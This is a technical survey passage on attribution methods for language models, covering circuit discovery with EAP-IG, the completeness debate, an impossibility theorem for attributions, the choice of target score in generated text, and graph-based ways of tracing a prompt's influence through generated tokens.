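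Combining methods has raised some scores further. In the 2025 competition that Arad and colleagues describe, Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which edges to remove. This raised the CPR for the indirect-object task on GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43. Nikankin and colleagues found that some edges had positive EAP-IG scores in some samples of the data and negative scores in others. Their method drops these edges and changes how it selects the rest. It matched or improved on EAP-IG's CMD in most cases, but did worse on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, where its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG with blended inputs.

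A circuit can score well or badly depending on what replaces the rest of the model. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports a neuron-level test on Llama-3.2-1B with the indirect-object task. On a patching measure, the EAP-IG circuit had a perfect score of 1.000 and the EAP circuit scored 0.893. When everything outside the circuit was set to zero, however, the EAP-IG circuit kept only 24% of the model's preference for the right name, and the EAP circuit scored −35%, which means it favoured the wrong name.

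*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a less favourable result. In four models, EAP-IG circuits kept 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79% to 99%. EAP-IG needed larger circuits to reach half of the full accuracy. Redundant or interacting edges could explain the gap, because EAP-IG scores every edge in the intact model, whereas ACDC takes account of the edges it has already removed.

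### Different circuits for the same task

A task can have more than one faithful circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. For the indirect-object task in an instruction-tuned Llama model, the index between the EAP-IG and endpoint-average circuits was only 0.071. Hanna and colleagues had found these two methods about equally faithful on that task in GPT-2 small. The models are different, but the results suggest that two methods can be equally faithful while selecting almost entirely different edges. On the greater-than task, the index for the typical circuit fell to 0.086 after changes to both how the method combines scores across examples and what it uses as replacement activations.

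*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examined how much EAP-IG's circuits change when researchers draw new examples of the same task. A modified method, CEAP, produced circuits at least as stable as EAP-IG's and about as faithful, so some of the instability comes from the scoring method rather than from the model using different components for different examples. The study also found that prompts built from different templates activate different circuits, which means that averaging over templates can mix several mechanisms.

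In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether a circuit recurs across examples of a task and whether it is specific to that task. They used five models, six tasks and 1,000 examples per task. For each example, they selected the 10% of units with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of its examples.

When the units were attention heads and whole feed-forward networks, the circuits from EAP-IG were consistent. In the median case, 88.6% of an example's units belonged to the task's circuit. But the circuits were not specific to their tasks, since removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's. When the units were individual neurons, removing a task's own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's, but in the median case only 3.9%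 of an example's neurons belonged to the task's circuit.

The attribution method affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. For whole components, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had a Jaccard index of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of 0.23. The two methods' scores for the same example had a rank correlation of only 0.36. A high EAP-IG score for a large component may therefore mean only that the model needs the component for almost everything. Removing the component and comparing the effect across unrelated tasks would test this.

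In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object to using prompt pairs at all, because the resulting circuit depends on which corrupted prompt we choose. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, uses paraphrases of the same prompt instead. It calculates the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights, finds the directions these gradients share, and scores each component by how much it contributes to those directions. On 12 tasks in two small models, the method did about as well as the EAP methods or better. Their evaluation still requires prompt pairs, because it replaces activations with corrupted ones.

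This dependence on the prompt pair is not necessarily a defect. Changing the corrupted prompt, like changing any baseline, changes what we are measuring, so we should expect a different circuit.

### The dispute over completeness

The method that performs best on average in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark doesn't satisfy completeness. This result is relevant to an argument in the comments on Apollo Research's post. One commenter rejects completeness, argues that the gradient at the baseline, whether zero or the mean, shouldn't matter, and extends the objection to attribution in general. Another, who defends completeness and wants scores to be normalised, asks whether the first would also reject Shapley values.

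The experiments partly contradict the critic's point about the baseline. Adding the gradient at the corrupted prompt to the gradient at the clean prompt gave much better circuits on several tasks. But the critic was talking about baselines made of zeros or averages, and a corrupted prompt is ordinary text. Liu and colleagues' results for zero embeddings support the critic, because large gradients near the baseline obscured the relevant word. The gradient at the baseline seems useful when the model processes the baseline normally.

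The case for completeness is clearest when units are redundant, because a complete method can't give every unit a score of 0 when the output has changed. Suppose the output is $\min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$ and both units go from 0 to 1. Patching either unit alone has no effect, because the other keeps the output at 1, even though the two together account for the whole output. Layer Integrated Gradients gives each unit 1/2.

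The drawback of a complete method is that it has to divide the effect of an interaction between the units. In the product network, we can't use completeness or the results of switching the units on and off to decide whether the shares should be 1/2 and 1/2 or 1/3 and 2/3.

Finding a circuit doesn't require completeness, as long as the important components rank near the top. We do need completeness to claim that certain units account for 30% of a change in a logit, because the scores must add up to the whole change. Even then, removing those units may not lower the logit by 30% of the change.

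### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that completeness combined with linearity limits what we can infer from attributions about the model's behaviour near the actual input, for example whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output.

Suppose the answer depends on which of two behaviours, $g^{(0)}$ or $g^{(1)}$, the model has when feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$. We see the attributions and guess. Specificity is the worst-case probability that we accept $g^{(0)}$ when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability that we reject it when $g^{(1)}$ is true. For every complete and linear method, and every rule for guessing from its scores,

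$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 on both, so no rule has a better guarantee than random guessing.

Besides completeness and linearity, the theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline lies outside the small range in question. The set of possible models must also contain functions that follow either behaviour inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but a set of only linear models does not.

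The proof uses models that depend only on feature $j$. Linearity lets us ignore the other features, and by completeness the score for feature $j$ equals the model's output at the actual value minus its output at the baseline. We can therefore give the feature any score by changing the function near the baseline, without affecting the model's behaviour near the input.

For example, let the actual value be 1, the baseline 0 and the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Within the range, one model computes $x$, which rises, and another computes $2 - x$, which falls. Both give 1 at the actual value. If each model's output follows a straight line from 0 at the baseline to its value at 0.8, the feature gets a score of 1 in both models. If the first model's output at the baseline is 3 instead, the feature's score becomes −2, although the output still rises within the range.

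By contrast, the gradient at the actual input answers the question correctly for small enough changes, though not always for larger ones.

A worst case could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered simple models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at $x = 1$ disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would help more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method did well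 on the three image datasets.

The theorem also applies to a hidden layer if we treat the upper part of the network, $G$, as the model and the units as its features. It covers Layer Integrated Gradients and conductance, which are both complete and linear there. Choosing a different path doesn't help, because the proof uses a function of one unit, for which every path gives the same score. A positive score therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing the unit's activation would raise the output, which matters to anyone who wants to steer a model by adjusting its activations. The theorem doesn't cover EAP-IG with blended inputs, because that method isn't complete, but it is no safer for steering, since it also averages gradients taken far from the actual input.

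Activation patching measures something different, because it moves the unit to its baseline value, outside the range that the theorem covers. If the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one unit, a complete and linear score equals the patching effect.

The result is about all the networks that could produce a given score, but in practice we have one network and can run it, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. For ten features and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to a 5% change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For hidden units, attributions can reduce the number of runs. Patching each of 4,096 units at one position takes 4,096 forward passes per prompt pair, while checking only the 50 highest-scoring units takes 50. This check can expose false positives among those 50, but it can't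 find units that the scores missed.

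## Which output is explained when a model generates step by step

Integrated Gradients explains one number at a time, but a language model that writes a 50-token answer computes a full list of logits at each of 50 steps. We therefore have to reduce these logits to a single target score before computing attributions. This could be one token's logit, the difference in score between two candidate answers, or the log-probability of the whole answer. Attributions for different target scores can rank the prompt's words differently, even for the same model and text.

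### Scores for a single token

Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens, "Paris" and "Lyon", and two words in the prompt matter. Their strengths, $x_1$ and $x_2$, go from 0 at the baseline to 1. The first word favours Paris, while the second suggests a French city and raises both logits equally:

$$z_{\text{Paris}} = x_1 + 3x_2, \qquad z_{\text{Lyon}} = 3x_2 .$$

The table gives the attributions for four target scores.

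| Target score | At the baseline | At the input | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of Paris | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Log-probability of Paris | −0.69 | −0.31 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Probability of Paris | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Logit of Paris minus logit of Lyon | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients attributes most of the logit for Paris to the second word, but none of the probability. Both results are correct, because the word raises the logit without making Paris more likely.

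The gradients show where the difference comes from. For token $v$ with logit $z_v$ and probability $p_v$,

$$\frac{\partial \log p_v}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial x_i} - \sum_u p_u \frac{\partial z_u}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_v}{\partial x_i} = p_v\,\frac{\partial \log p_v}{\partial x_i}.$$

The gradient of the log-probability of token $v$ is the gradient of its logit minus the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. The gradient of the probability is this difference multiplied by $p_v$. At any one point, $p_v$ is the same for every feature, so a single gradient ranks features identically for the probability and the log-probability. Integrated Gradients can rank them differently because $p_v$ changes along the path, so the probability gives more weight to points where the token is likely.

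For example, suppose one word raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 in the first half of the path, and another raises it from 0.1 to 0.8 in the second half. If the explained output is the log-probability, the first word gets an attribution of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ and the second gets $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. If it is the probability, they get 0.09 and 0.70.

Log-probabilities also hide effects on tokens that are already nearly certain. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which traces a model's behaviour to its training examples, shows that the derivative of $\log p_v$ with respect to the token's own logit is $1 - p_v$, which vanishes as $p_v$ approaches 1. The paper suggests using the log-odds, $\log\frac{p_v}{1-p_v}$, whose derivative with respect to that logit is always 1. If a prompt raises the log-odds of a token from 5 to 10, its log-probability rises by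 only 0.007. Nearly certain tokens are common in generated text, because the start of a long name often settles the rest. With a log-probability score, the prompt therefore receives little attribution for them, which is reasonable for explaining what made the text likely, but not for finding out what information the model used.

A method that splits a logit into a sum of contributions can't simply convert each contribution into a share of the probability, because the softmax is not linear. *IG-Lens* includes the softmax in the function it integrates, so completeness holds for the probability itself.

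### Contrasts between two answers

The last row of the table explains why the model prefers one token to another. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) introduced this kind of target for language models, calling the rejected token the foil. A contrast removes the choice between logits and log-probabilities, because both log-probabilities subtract the same normalising term:

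$$\log p_a - \log p_b = z_a - z_b .$$

The attribution for a contrast is the attribution for token $a$ minus the attribution for token $b$, by linearity. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses the same subtraction with its own method, which traces each token's contribution to the logits.

Subtracting one answer's scores from the other's no longer gives the score for the contrast if the scores are sizes rather than signed attributions. The 2022 paper adapts a score that adds up the absolute values of the entries in a token's gradient. If the gradients for the two answers are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both have size 1, so subtracting the sizes gives 0. But the gradient of the contrast is $(1,-1)$, which has size 2. The paper therefore subtracts the gradients before measuring the size.

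A contrast needs a suitable foil, which can be hard to find in real text. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of a wrong token and a foil in 926 failures by small Qwen3 models. Four language models proposed the earliest token at which each answer went wrong, and people checked the cases where at least two of the models agreed. The foil had to bring the answer back on course, and the Qwen3 model's logit for the wrong token had to exceed its logit for the foil by more than 1. About a fifth of the failures met these conditions, including 41% of those in mathematics and between 17% and 21% of those in instruction following, coding and agent tasks.

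Tan and colleagues then explained the logit differences with AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. They found it informative for some failures but not for others. The strict conditions make the pairs easier to interpret, but they also select errors that depend on one token. An answer that goes wrong gradually has no single logit difference to explain.

We can also explain a prediction without choosing an output token. Liu and colleagues propose two targets for this. Fisher Scope finds the direction in which a small change to the final hidden state would most alter the whole probability distribution, and scores each input token by how strongly it moves the state in that direction. Temperature Scope explains the length of the final hidden state, which controls how concentrated the distribution is.

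In the token-removal test described earlier, the better of these two significantly beat the better of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, even though the test measures the log-probability of the correct next token, which neither of the two uses. This comparison changes both the method and the target. Comparing Temperature Scope with a third version, Semantic Scope, isolates the effect of the target, because Semantic Scope makes the same calculation for the correct token's logit. On missing last words, Temperature Scope scored 1.86 and Semantic Scope 1.68 with Qwen2.5 1.5B, but they scored 1.32 and 1.30 with LLaMA-3.2 1B. Dropping the target token therefore improves the score in some models but makes almost no difference in others.

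### Adding up a whole answer

To explain a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the usual target is its log-probability, because the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum:

$$F(x) = \log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x), \qquad f_t(x) = \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients at every point on the path. If every step uses the same baseline and path, the attribution to input $i$ is therefore

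$$\mathrm{IG}_i(F) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{IG}_i(f_t).$$

Explaining the answer as a single sum saves a great deal of computation, because a transformer can score all the tokens of a finished answer in one forward pass. With 50 points on the path, explaining a 500-token answer this way takes 50 forward and backward passes, whereas explaining each token separately takes 25,000. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* that Integrated Gradients can take more than 10 hours to explain a 5,000-token generation. That time is for explaining the output token by token, which is unnecessary if we only need the total.

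The total can hide effects at individual steps. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and two words in the prompt affect their log-probabilities as follows.

| Word in the prompt | First answer token | Second answer token | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Second word | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Both words | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 5 |

The first word has a larger effect at each step, but its effects cancel, so its total score is zero. Although that score is correct for the word's net effect on the probability of this answer, it doesn't mean the model ignored the word. Adding absolute values shows the effects that canceled, but the resulting scores no longer sum to the change in the answer's log-probability. A per-step table avoids this problem but requires separate calculations for each step.

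The sum also gives more influence to steps where the prompt changes the log-probability a lot. Dividing by the number of tokens changes the scale but not the ranking of the words, so it doesn't remove this effect.

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) use layer Integrated Gradients with 25 steps and take the summed log-probability as the target. They attribute a model's multiple-choice answer to the words of the question, then do the same for the explanation the model writes afterwards. If the model relies on the same words for both, the two sets of scores should agree.

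How well the two sets of scores agree depends heavily on the measure. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of commonsense questions, the rank correlation averaged 0.42, while the cosine similarity, which also depends on the sizes of the scores, averaged 0.017. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the model preserves the ranking of the words better than the sizes of their scores. They prefer the rank correlation because it separates better explanations from worse ones more clearly. Neither measure can detect effects that cancelled within the answer or the explanation, since both start from totals.

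### The Attribution Contract

The choice of target score doesn't settle which tokens can receive credit. When a model writes the tenth token of an answer, the first nine are part of its input, although the model wrote them itself. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* argues that attributions for generated text have no fixed meaning until we specify five things, whose initials spell SCOPE:

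- *Score*: the number we divide among the features, such as a logit or a log-probability.
- *Conditioning*: everything that stays at its actual value along the path.
- *Output*: the token, intermediate state or text that we want to explain.
- *Process*: how the model generates the output, for example from left to right or by denoising.
- *Eligible features*: the parts of the input or the process that can receive attribution.

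Nguyen describes three settings for models that write one token at a time. The table uses $y_{<t}$ for the generated prefix before token $y_t$.

| Setting | Score | What stays fixed | Eligible features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | $\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | Nothing | Prompt and prefix |
| Prompt-conditioned | $\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | Prefix | Prompt |
| Span-level prompt | $\log p(y \mid x)$ | All generated tokens | Prompt |

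The paper illustrates these settings with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". In the local setting, most of the attribution for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. In the prompt-conditioned setting, it goes mainly to "black". The span-level setting attributes the French sentence as a whole to the English words, so "dog" can get credit for "chien" as well.

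Diffusion models have no single next token, so the three settings for them divide the process differently.

| Setting | Score | Eligible features |
|---|---|---|
| State-level | Log-probability of an intermediate state, given the prompt and earlier states | Prompt and earlier states |
| Denoising-stage | Fall in the final text's log-probability after disturbing one stage | Denoising stages |
| Prompt-to-output | Log-probability of the final text | Prompt |

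If a diffusion model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", we can explain a partly filled version of the answer (the state-level setting), identify when the model settled on "Paris" (the denoising-stage setting), or determine whether "France" or "capital" contributed more to it (the prompt-to-output setting). Nguyen points out that the final log-probability doesn't split naturally into one term per stage, whereas it does for a model that writes from left to right. He therefore suggests scoring each stage with an intervention rather than with gradients. The output being explained can be text that the model wrote or a fixed reference text. Aswal and Hudelot used the model's own text in an experiment on filling gaps in stories.

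The five parts of the contract define the question but don't determine a unique set of scores. Two people could agree on all five and still get different attributions if one uses zero embeddings as the baseline for the prompt and the other uses mask tokens. They could also use different paths or attribution methods. Anyone trying to reproduce a result needs to know these choices as well as the five parts.

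### Keeping the generated prefix off the path

Nguyen holds the prefix fixed by using zero embeddings as the baseline for the prompt positions and the actual embeddings as the baseline for the generated positions. The factor $x_i - x_i'$ is therefore zero at the generated positions, so they get exactly zero attribution. But they are still present in every forward pass, so they affect the gradients for the prompt.

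This differs from scoring every token and then deleting the prefix's scores. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two words in the prompt and $y$ a generated token, all with a value of 1, and let the target score be $x_1y + 0.7x_2$. The table compares the two procedures.

| Procedure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three start at 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| All three start at 0, then we delete the score of $y$ | 0.5 | 0.7 | none | 1.2 |
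| $y$ stays at 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.7 |

Deleting the score leaves $x_2$ ranked above $x_1$, and the remaining total of 1.2 is less than the change in the target score. Holding $y$ fixed reverses the ranking because $x_1$ gets all of the term it shares with $y$. The totals in the first and third rows match only because the target score is zero at both baselines.

At a hidden layer, fixing the generated tokens does not fix the activations at their positions. Take the earlier example in which a layer copies the number 3 from position 1 to position 2 and the output equals the copy. Suppose position 1 belongs to the prompt and position 2 to a generated token. If we blank out the prompt and keep the generated token, the activation at position 2 after the copying layer still changes and gets all 3 units of attribution. If we freeze that activation as well, the output doesn't change and nothing gets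 any attribution, although the output depends entirely on the prompt. We therefore have to say whether "fixed" refers to tokens or to activations. Fixing the tokens keeps the prompt's whole effect in the total, but some of that effect is attributed to generated positions.

### The self-attribution fallacy

Nguyen gives the example of a model that invents a fact while summarising a document. An engineer computes attributions for the invented word over both the document and the partial summary, and finds that most of the attribution goes to the words just before it. This does not show that the document had nothing to do with the error. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for drawing conclusions about the prompt from the attribution to a model's own generated tokens.

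The scores may be correct, since the preceding words do help to predict the next one. But the engineer wanted to know which part of the document led to the invented fact. To find out, the engineer needs to hold the partial summary fixed and attribute the invented text to the document alone. This identifies a passage in the document, whereas the original scores point to the way the model continues its own text.

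Nguyen measured how much attribution the prefix receives on 120 factual questions with short answers, using the same model (OLMoE), target score and zero baseline as in his expert-routing experiment. On average, the generated prefix received 29% of the absolute attribution, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to the tokens that format the conversation, mostly to the marker at the very beginning, which acts as an attention sink. Without the formatting tokens, the prefix's share rises to about 45% and the question's to about 39%.

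These percentages are rough. They are based on absolute values, so a part of the input can have a large share even if its positive and negative scores nearly cancel, leaving a small net effect. The zero baseline may also inflate the share of the first tokens, as it did in Liu and colleagues' example with "Columbia". In the expert-routing experiment on the same model, the sums of the computed attributions were far from the totals they should have matched. Still, the figures are good evidence that a model's own words can receive as much attribution as the question, even in short answers.

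The share can be much larger when a model reasons at length before answering. Pan and colleagues used AttnLRP to explain Qwen3 8B's answers to questions whose clues were scattered through a long text. The reasoning tokens received about 80% of the attribution, rising to more than 90% as the reasoning grew longer. When the researchers ranked only the input tokens, the top 10% contained 26% of the important ones at first but less than 10% with reasoning. Removing the reasoning tokens from the ranking therefore does not correct the input tokens' scores.

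Pan and colleagues describe this as a loss of faithfulness, while Nguyen would say that the scores are a correct answer to a local question. Both descriptions are reasonable. The answer depends directly on the reasoning just before it, but someone looking for the clues in the original text needs a different calculation.

Holding the prefix fixed only partly solves the problem, because it measures what the prompt adds once the earlier words are in place and leaves out the prompt's effect on which earlier words the model chose. If the partial summary already contains the first half of an invented name, the document may receive almost no attribution for the second half, even if it led the model to produce the name. A low score for the prompt in the prompt-conditioned setting therefore doesn't prove that the prompt was irrelevant, just as a high score for the prefix didn't.

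### How much the choices change the rankings

Nguyen also measured how much the ranking of prompt tokens changed when he varied one choice and kept the rest the same. The table gives the rank correlation between the two rankings and the share of the top five tokens they have in common, averaged over the 120 questions.

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Overlap in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
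| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Prefix eligible and prefix fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Changing the score of a single token therefore had about as much effect as making the prefix ineligible. On average, only two or three of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens stayed in the top five. Attributions for the log-probability and the probability agreed least, although both scores always put candidate output tokens in the same order. The gradients of these two scores rank the features identically at each point along the path, so any disagreement must come from how the points are combined.

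Part of the disagreement may be numerical error. Comparing two runs with the same score but different numbers of integration steps would show how stable the rankings are, but the paper doesn't do this. This matters especially for OLMoE, because switching experts along the path makes its attributions unreliable. The comparison in the last row also changes the baseline at the generated positions and two parts of the contract, the conditioning and the eligible features.

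Nguyen's rule for testing attributions is to change only the eligible features, hold the rest fixed, and measure the effect on the same score that the attributions explain. For a whole answer, this means altering the prompt and recalculating the probability of the original answer. Letting the model write a new answer would test something else. Deleting tokens makes no sense for denoising stages, so a test has to remove or disturb a stage and run the process to the end.

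He followed this rule for the local setting in the OLMoE tests mentioned earlier. The attribution order beat a random one for 91% of the generated tokens when he removed tokens and 78% when he added them back. Each test changed up to 12 tokens and used five random orders. These results support the rankings in which the prefix was eligible. They don't show whether the rankings with the prefix fixed are equally good, or which of the three single-token scores gives the best ranking.

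The study has other limits, most of which Nguyen acknowledges. It uses only 120 of the 3,610 questions in the set, and their short answers leave little room for a long prefix to build up. Every result uses Integrated Gradients, and the ranking experiments use one model. Nguyen doesn't claim that the six settings cover every question, and the framework doesn't include a way to choose between them. The experiments also don't compare single-token with span-level rankings or calculate attributions for denoising stages. The contract is most useful as a checklist for stating what a set of scores means, and the evidence so far that the choices matter in practice covers only some of its parts.

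### Other ways of combining steps

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, describe a common procedure they call "row attribution", which explains each output token separately, sets the scores of generated tokens to zero and adds up the rest. They object that this discards the influence of generated tokens on each other and gives every output token equal weight. Nguyen sees such methods as answering different questions rather than competing. That view is fair if users present row attribution as a measure of only the prompt's direct effect on each token, but the objection applies if they present it as an explanation of how the model reasoned from the prompt to the answer.

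*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) also explains each predicted token's logit and discards the scores of generated tokens, but it averages the remaining scores over the steps instead of adding them. For Integrated Gradients, this would be the same as explaining the average logit. Unlike a sum of log-probabilities, the average logit doesn't determine how likely the whole answer is, so a word that raises the logits of all tokens in the vocabulary equally would get a high score without affecting the answer's probability.

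In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) explain one token at a time using second derivatives and the effects of masking. For a longer span, they add up the scores for each step, so the amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the span's length. Their scores are never negative, so effects of 2 and −2 in the two-word example above could not cancel, but the scores also couldn't show that the word made the second answer token less likely.

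Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, saves time by combining the steps before calculating scores. At each layer, it adds up the hidden states of all the tokens in the span, then measures how much smaller this sum would be without a given input token's contribution, treating negative results as zero. This takes one pass for the whole span, but hidden states that point in opposite directions can cancel in the sum. Pan and colleagues say that the scores measure how much of a token's information reaches the span, not its causal effect. The scores therefore do not divide the answer's log-probability among the input tokens.

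*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the log-probability of an answer among tokens. It runs the model twice on the same stored answer, once with the original prompt and once with the tokens of interest replaced by an end-of-text token. It then works backwards through the network, using the actual change in each operation's output between the two runs instead of a gradient. The scores can be negative and add up to the change in the answer's log-probability. The answer's tokens get a score of zero because they are the same in both runs.

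DeltaTrace needs no points between the two runs, but it lacks implementation invariance, so its attributions can depend on how the network computes a function. When two factors of a product change together, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally. For $x_1x_2^2$, with both variables going from 0 to 1, Integrated Gradients always gives 1/3 to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$. DeltaTrace gives 1/2 to each if the network squares $x_2$ and then multiplies by $x_1$, but 1/4 to $x_1$ and 3/4 to $x_2$ if the network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then by $x_2$ again.

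In tests on Qwen3 8B, Liang and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring tokens in 20 steps and recalculated the log-probability of the stored answer. DeltaTrace had the lowest area under the curve (lower is better) on 10 of 13 tasks. On mathematics problems, its area was 0.232, compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace. FlashTrace did better when a question asked for eight separate items, with 0.352 against 0.429 for DeltaTrace. The test favours DeltaTrace because both use the same replacement token and the same score, while FlashTrace measures something else. DeltaTrace also found more of the sentences that contained the requested information on all six retrieval tasks. This evidence is more independent because the annotations don't depend on the replacement token.

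Conversations with many turns require grouping the inputs too. *Tokengeist* (2026) explains any chosen span of a model's reply and combines the token scores into sentence scores. It then gives each earlier turn the score of its strongest sentence, so a long turn doesn't rank high merely because it has many sentences. But a turn with ten sentences scoring 0.1 each ranks below a turn with one sentence scoring 0.2, although the first turn's total is five times as large.

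*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) studies models that read images as well as text. Its method first builds a table of how much each token directly contributes to every later token, including generated ones. The user can then choose which part of the response to explain, from one token to the whole text, and combine the direct contributions with those that pass through intermediate reasoning.

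## Influence that passes through earlier steps

A prompt influences a later token directly, because the model reads the prompt at every step, and indirectly, because the prompt helped determine the earlier tokens that the model also reads. Suppose a model writes two tokens, each either "red" or "blue". The first token is "red" with probability 0.9 given the actual prompt and 0.1 given the baseline prompt. The second token always copies the first.

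If we hold the first token fixed at "red", the second is "red" with probability 1 under both prompts, so the prompt gets zero credit. But if we change the prompt and let the model write both tokens again, the probability that the second token is "red" rises from 0.1 to 0.9, entirely through the prompt's effect on the first token. We answer a narrower question when we hold the prefix fixed, as *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* acknowledges.

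### Splitting the effect

To include both kinds of influence, we add up the probability of the second token over every possible first token:

$$p(y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{y_1} p(y_1 \mid x)\,p(y_2 \mid x, y_1).$$

The change from a baseline prompt $x'$ to the actual prompt $x$ then has a direct and a passed-on part:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{y_1} p(y_1 \mid x)\big[p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - p(y_2 \mid x', y_1)\big]}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{y_1} \big[p(y_1 \mid x) - p(y_1 \mid x')\big]\,p(y_2 \mid x', y_1)}_{\text{passed on}} .$$

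In the copying example, the direct part is 0 and the passed-on part is 0.8.

The split is not unique when the two kinds of influence interact. Suppose the model copies the first token under the actual prompt but picks the second token at random under the baseline prompt, and the probability that the second token is "red" rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The formula gives a direct effect of 0.4 and a passed-on effect of 0. If we instead measure the passed-on effect under the actual prompt, where the model copies, it is 0.8 and the direct effect is −0.4, which also add up to 0.4.

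Explaining the whole answer avoids part of the problem. In the copying example, the probability of "red red" rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so its log-probability rises by $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. Integrated Gradients attributes all of this increase to the prompt, even with the answer held fixed. The increase comes from the step at which the model wrote the first token. This calculation doesn't give the prompt's influence on the second token alone, which we need when the first token is a step of reasoning and the second is the final answer.

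### Why gradients stop at a sampled token

To sample the first token, a computer can draw a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 and write "red" if $r$ is below the probability of "red", and "blue" otherwise. Suppose this probability is $0.1 + 0.8\alpha$ as the input moves from the baseline prompt ($\alpha = 0$) to the actual one ($\alpha = 1$). If $r = 0.4$, the token changes from "blue" to "red" at $\alpha = 0.375$. The gradient is zero on either side of this jump, and Integrated Gradients misses jumps in a model's output, so the prompt gets no credit for changing the token. The same happens if the computer always chooses the most probable token, except that the jump is at $\alpha = 0.5$.

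The probabilities themselves change smoothly. Before sampling, the second token has probability $0.1 + 0.8\alpha$ of being "red". The slope is 0.8 along the whole path, so Integrated Gradients gives the prompt the correct 0.8. But for longer texts, this probability is a sum over every possible prefix. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prefixes of ten tokens. We could estimate the sum by generating many replies, but most methods use one stored reply and estimate the passed-on influence by combining direct scores.

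### Attribution graphs

Walker and Ewetz do this with a framework called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). It can use any method, including Integrated Gradients, that scores how much earlier tokens contributed to the next one.

1. For each generated token, score every earlier token, whether it belongs to the prompt or to the reply.
2. Replace negative scores with zero.
3. Divide each generated token's incoming scores by their sum, so that they become weights that add up to 1.
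4. For every route from a prompt token to the token being explained, multiply the weights along the route. Add up the results for all routes.

Take a prompt of two words and a reply of two tokens, with the following scores.

| Generated token | First prompt word | Second prompt word | First generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, raw scores | 3 | 1 | none |
| First, weights | 0.75 | 0.25 | none |
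| Second, raw scores | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Second, weights | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The first prompt word has no direct weight for the second generated token, but it influences that token through the first generated token, with a weight of $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$. The second prompt word has a direct weight of 0.2 and also acts through the first generated token, for a total of $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.4$. Row attribution, which deletes the scores of generated tokens, would give the two words −2 and 1, ranking the second word above the first.

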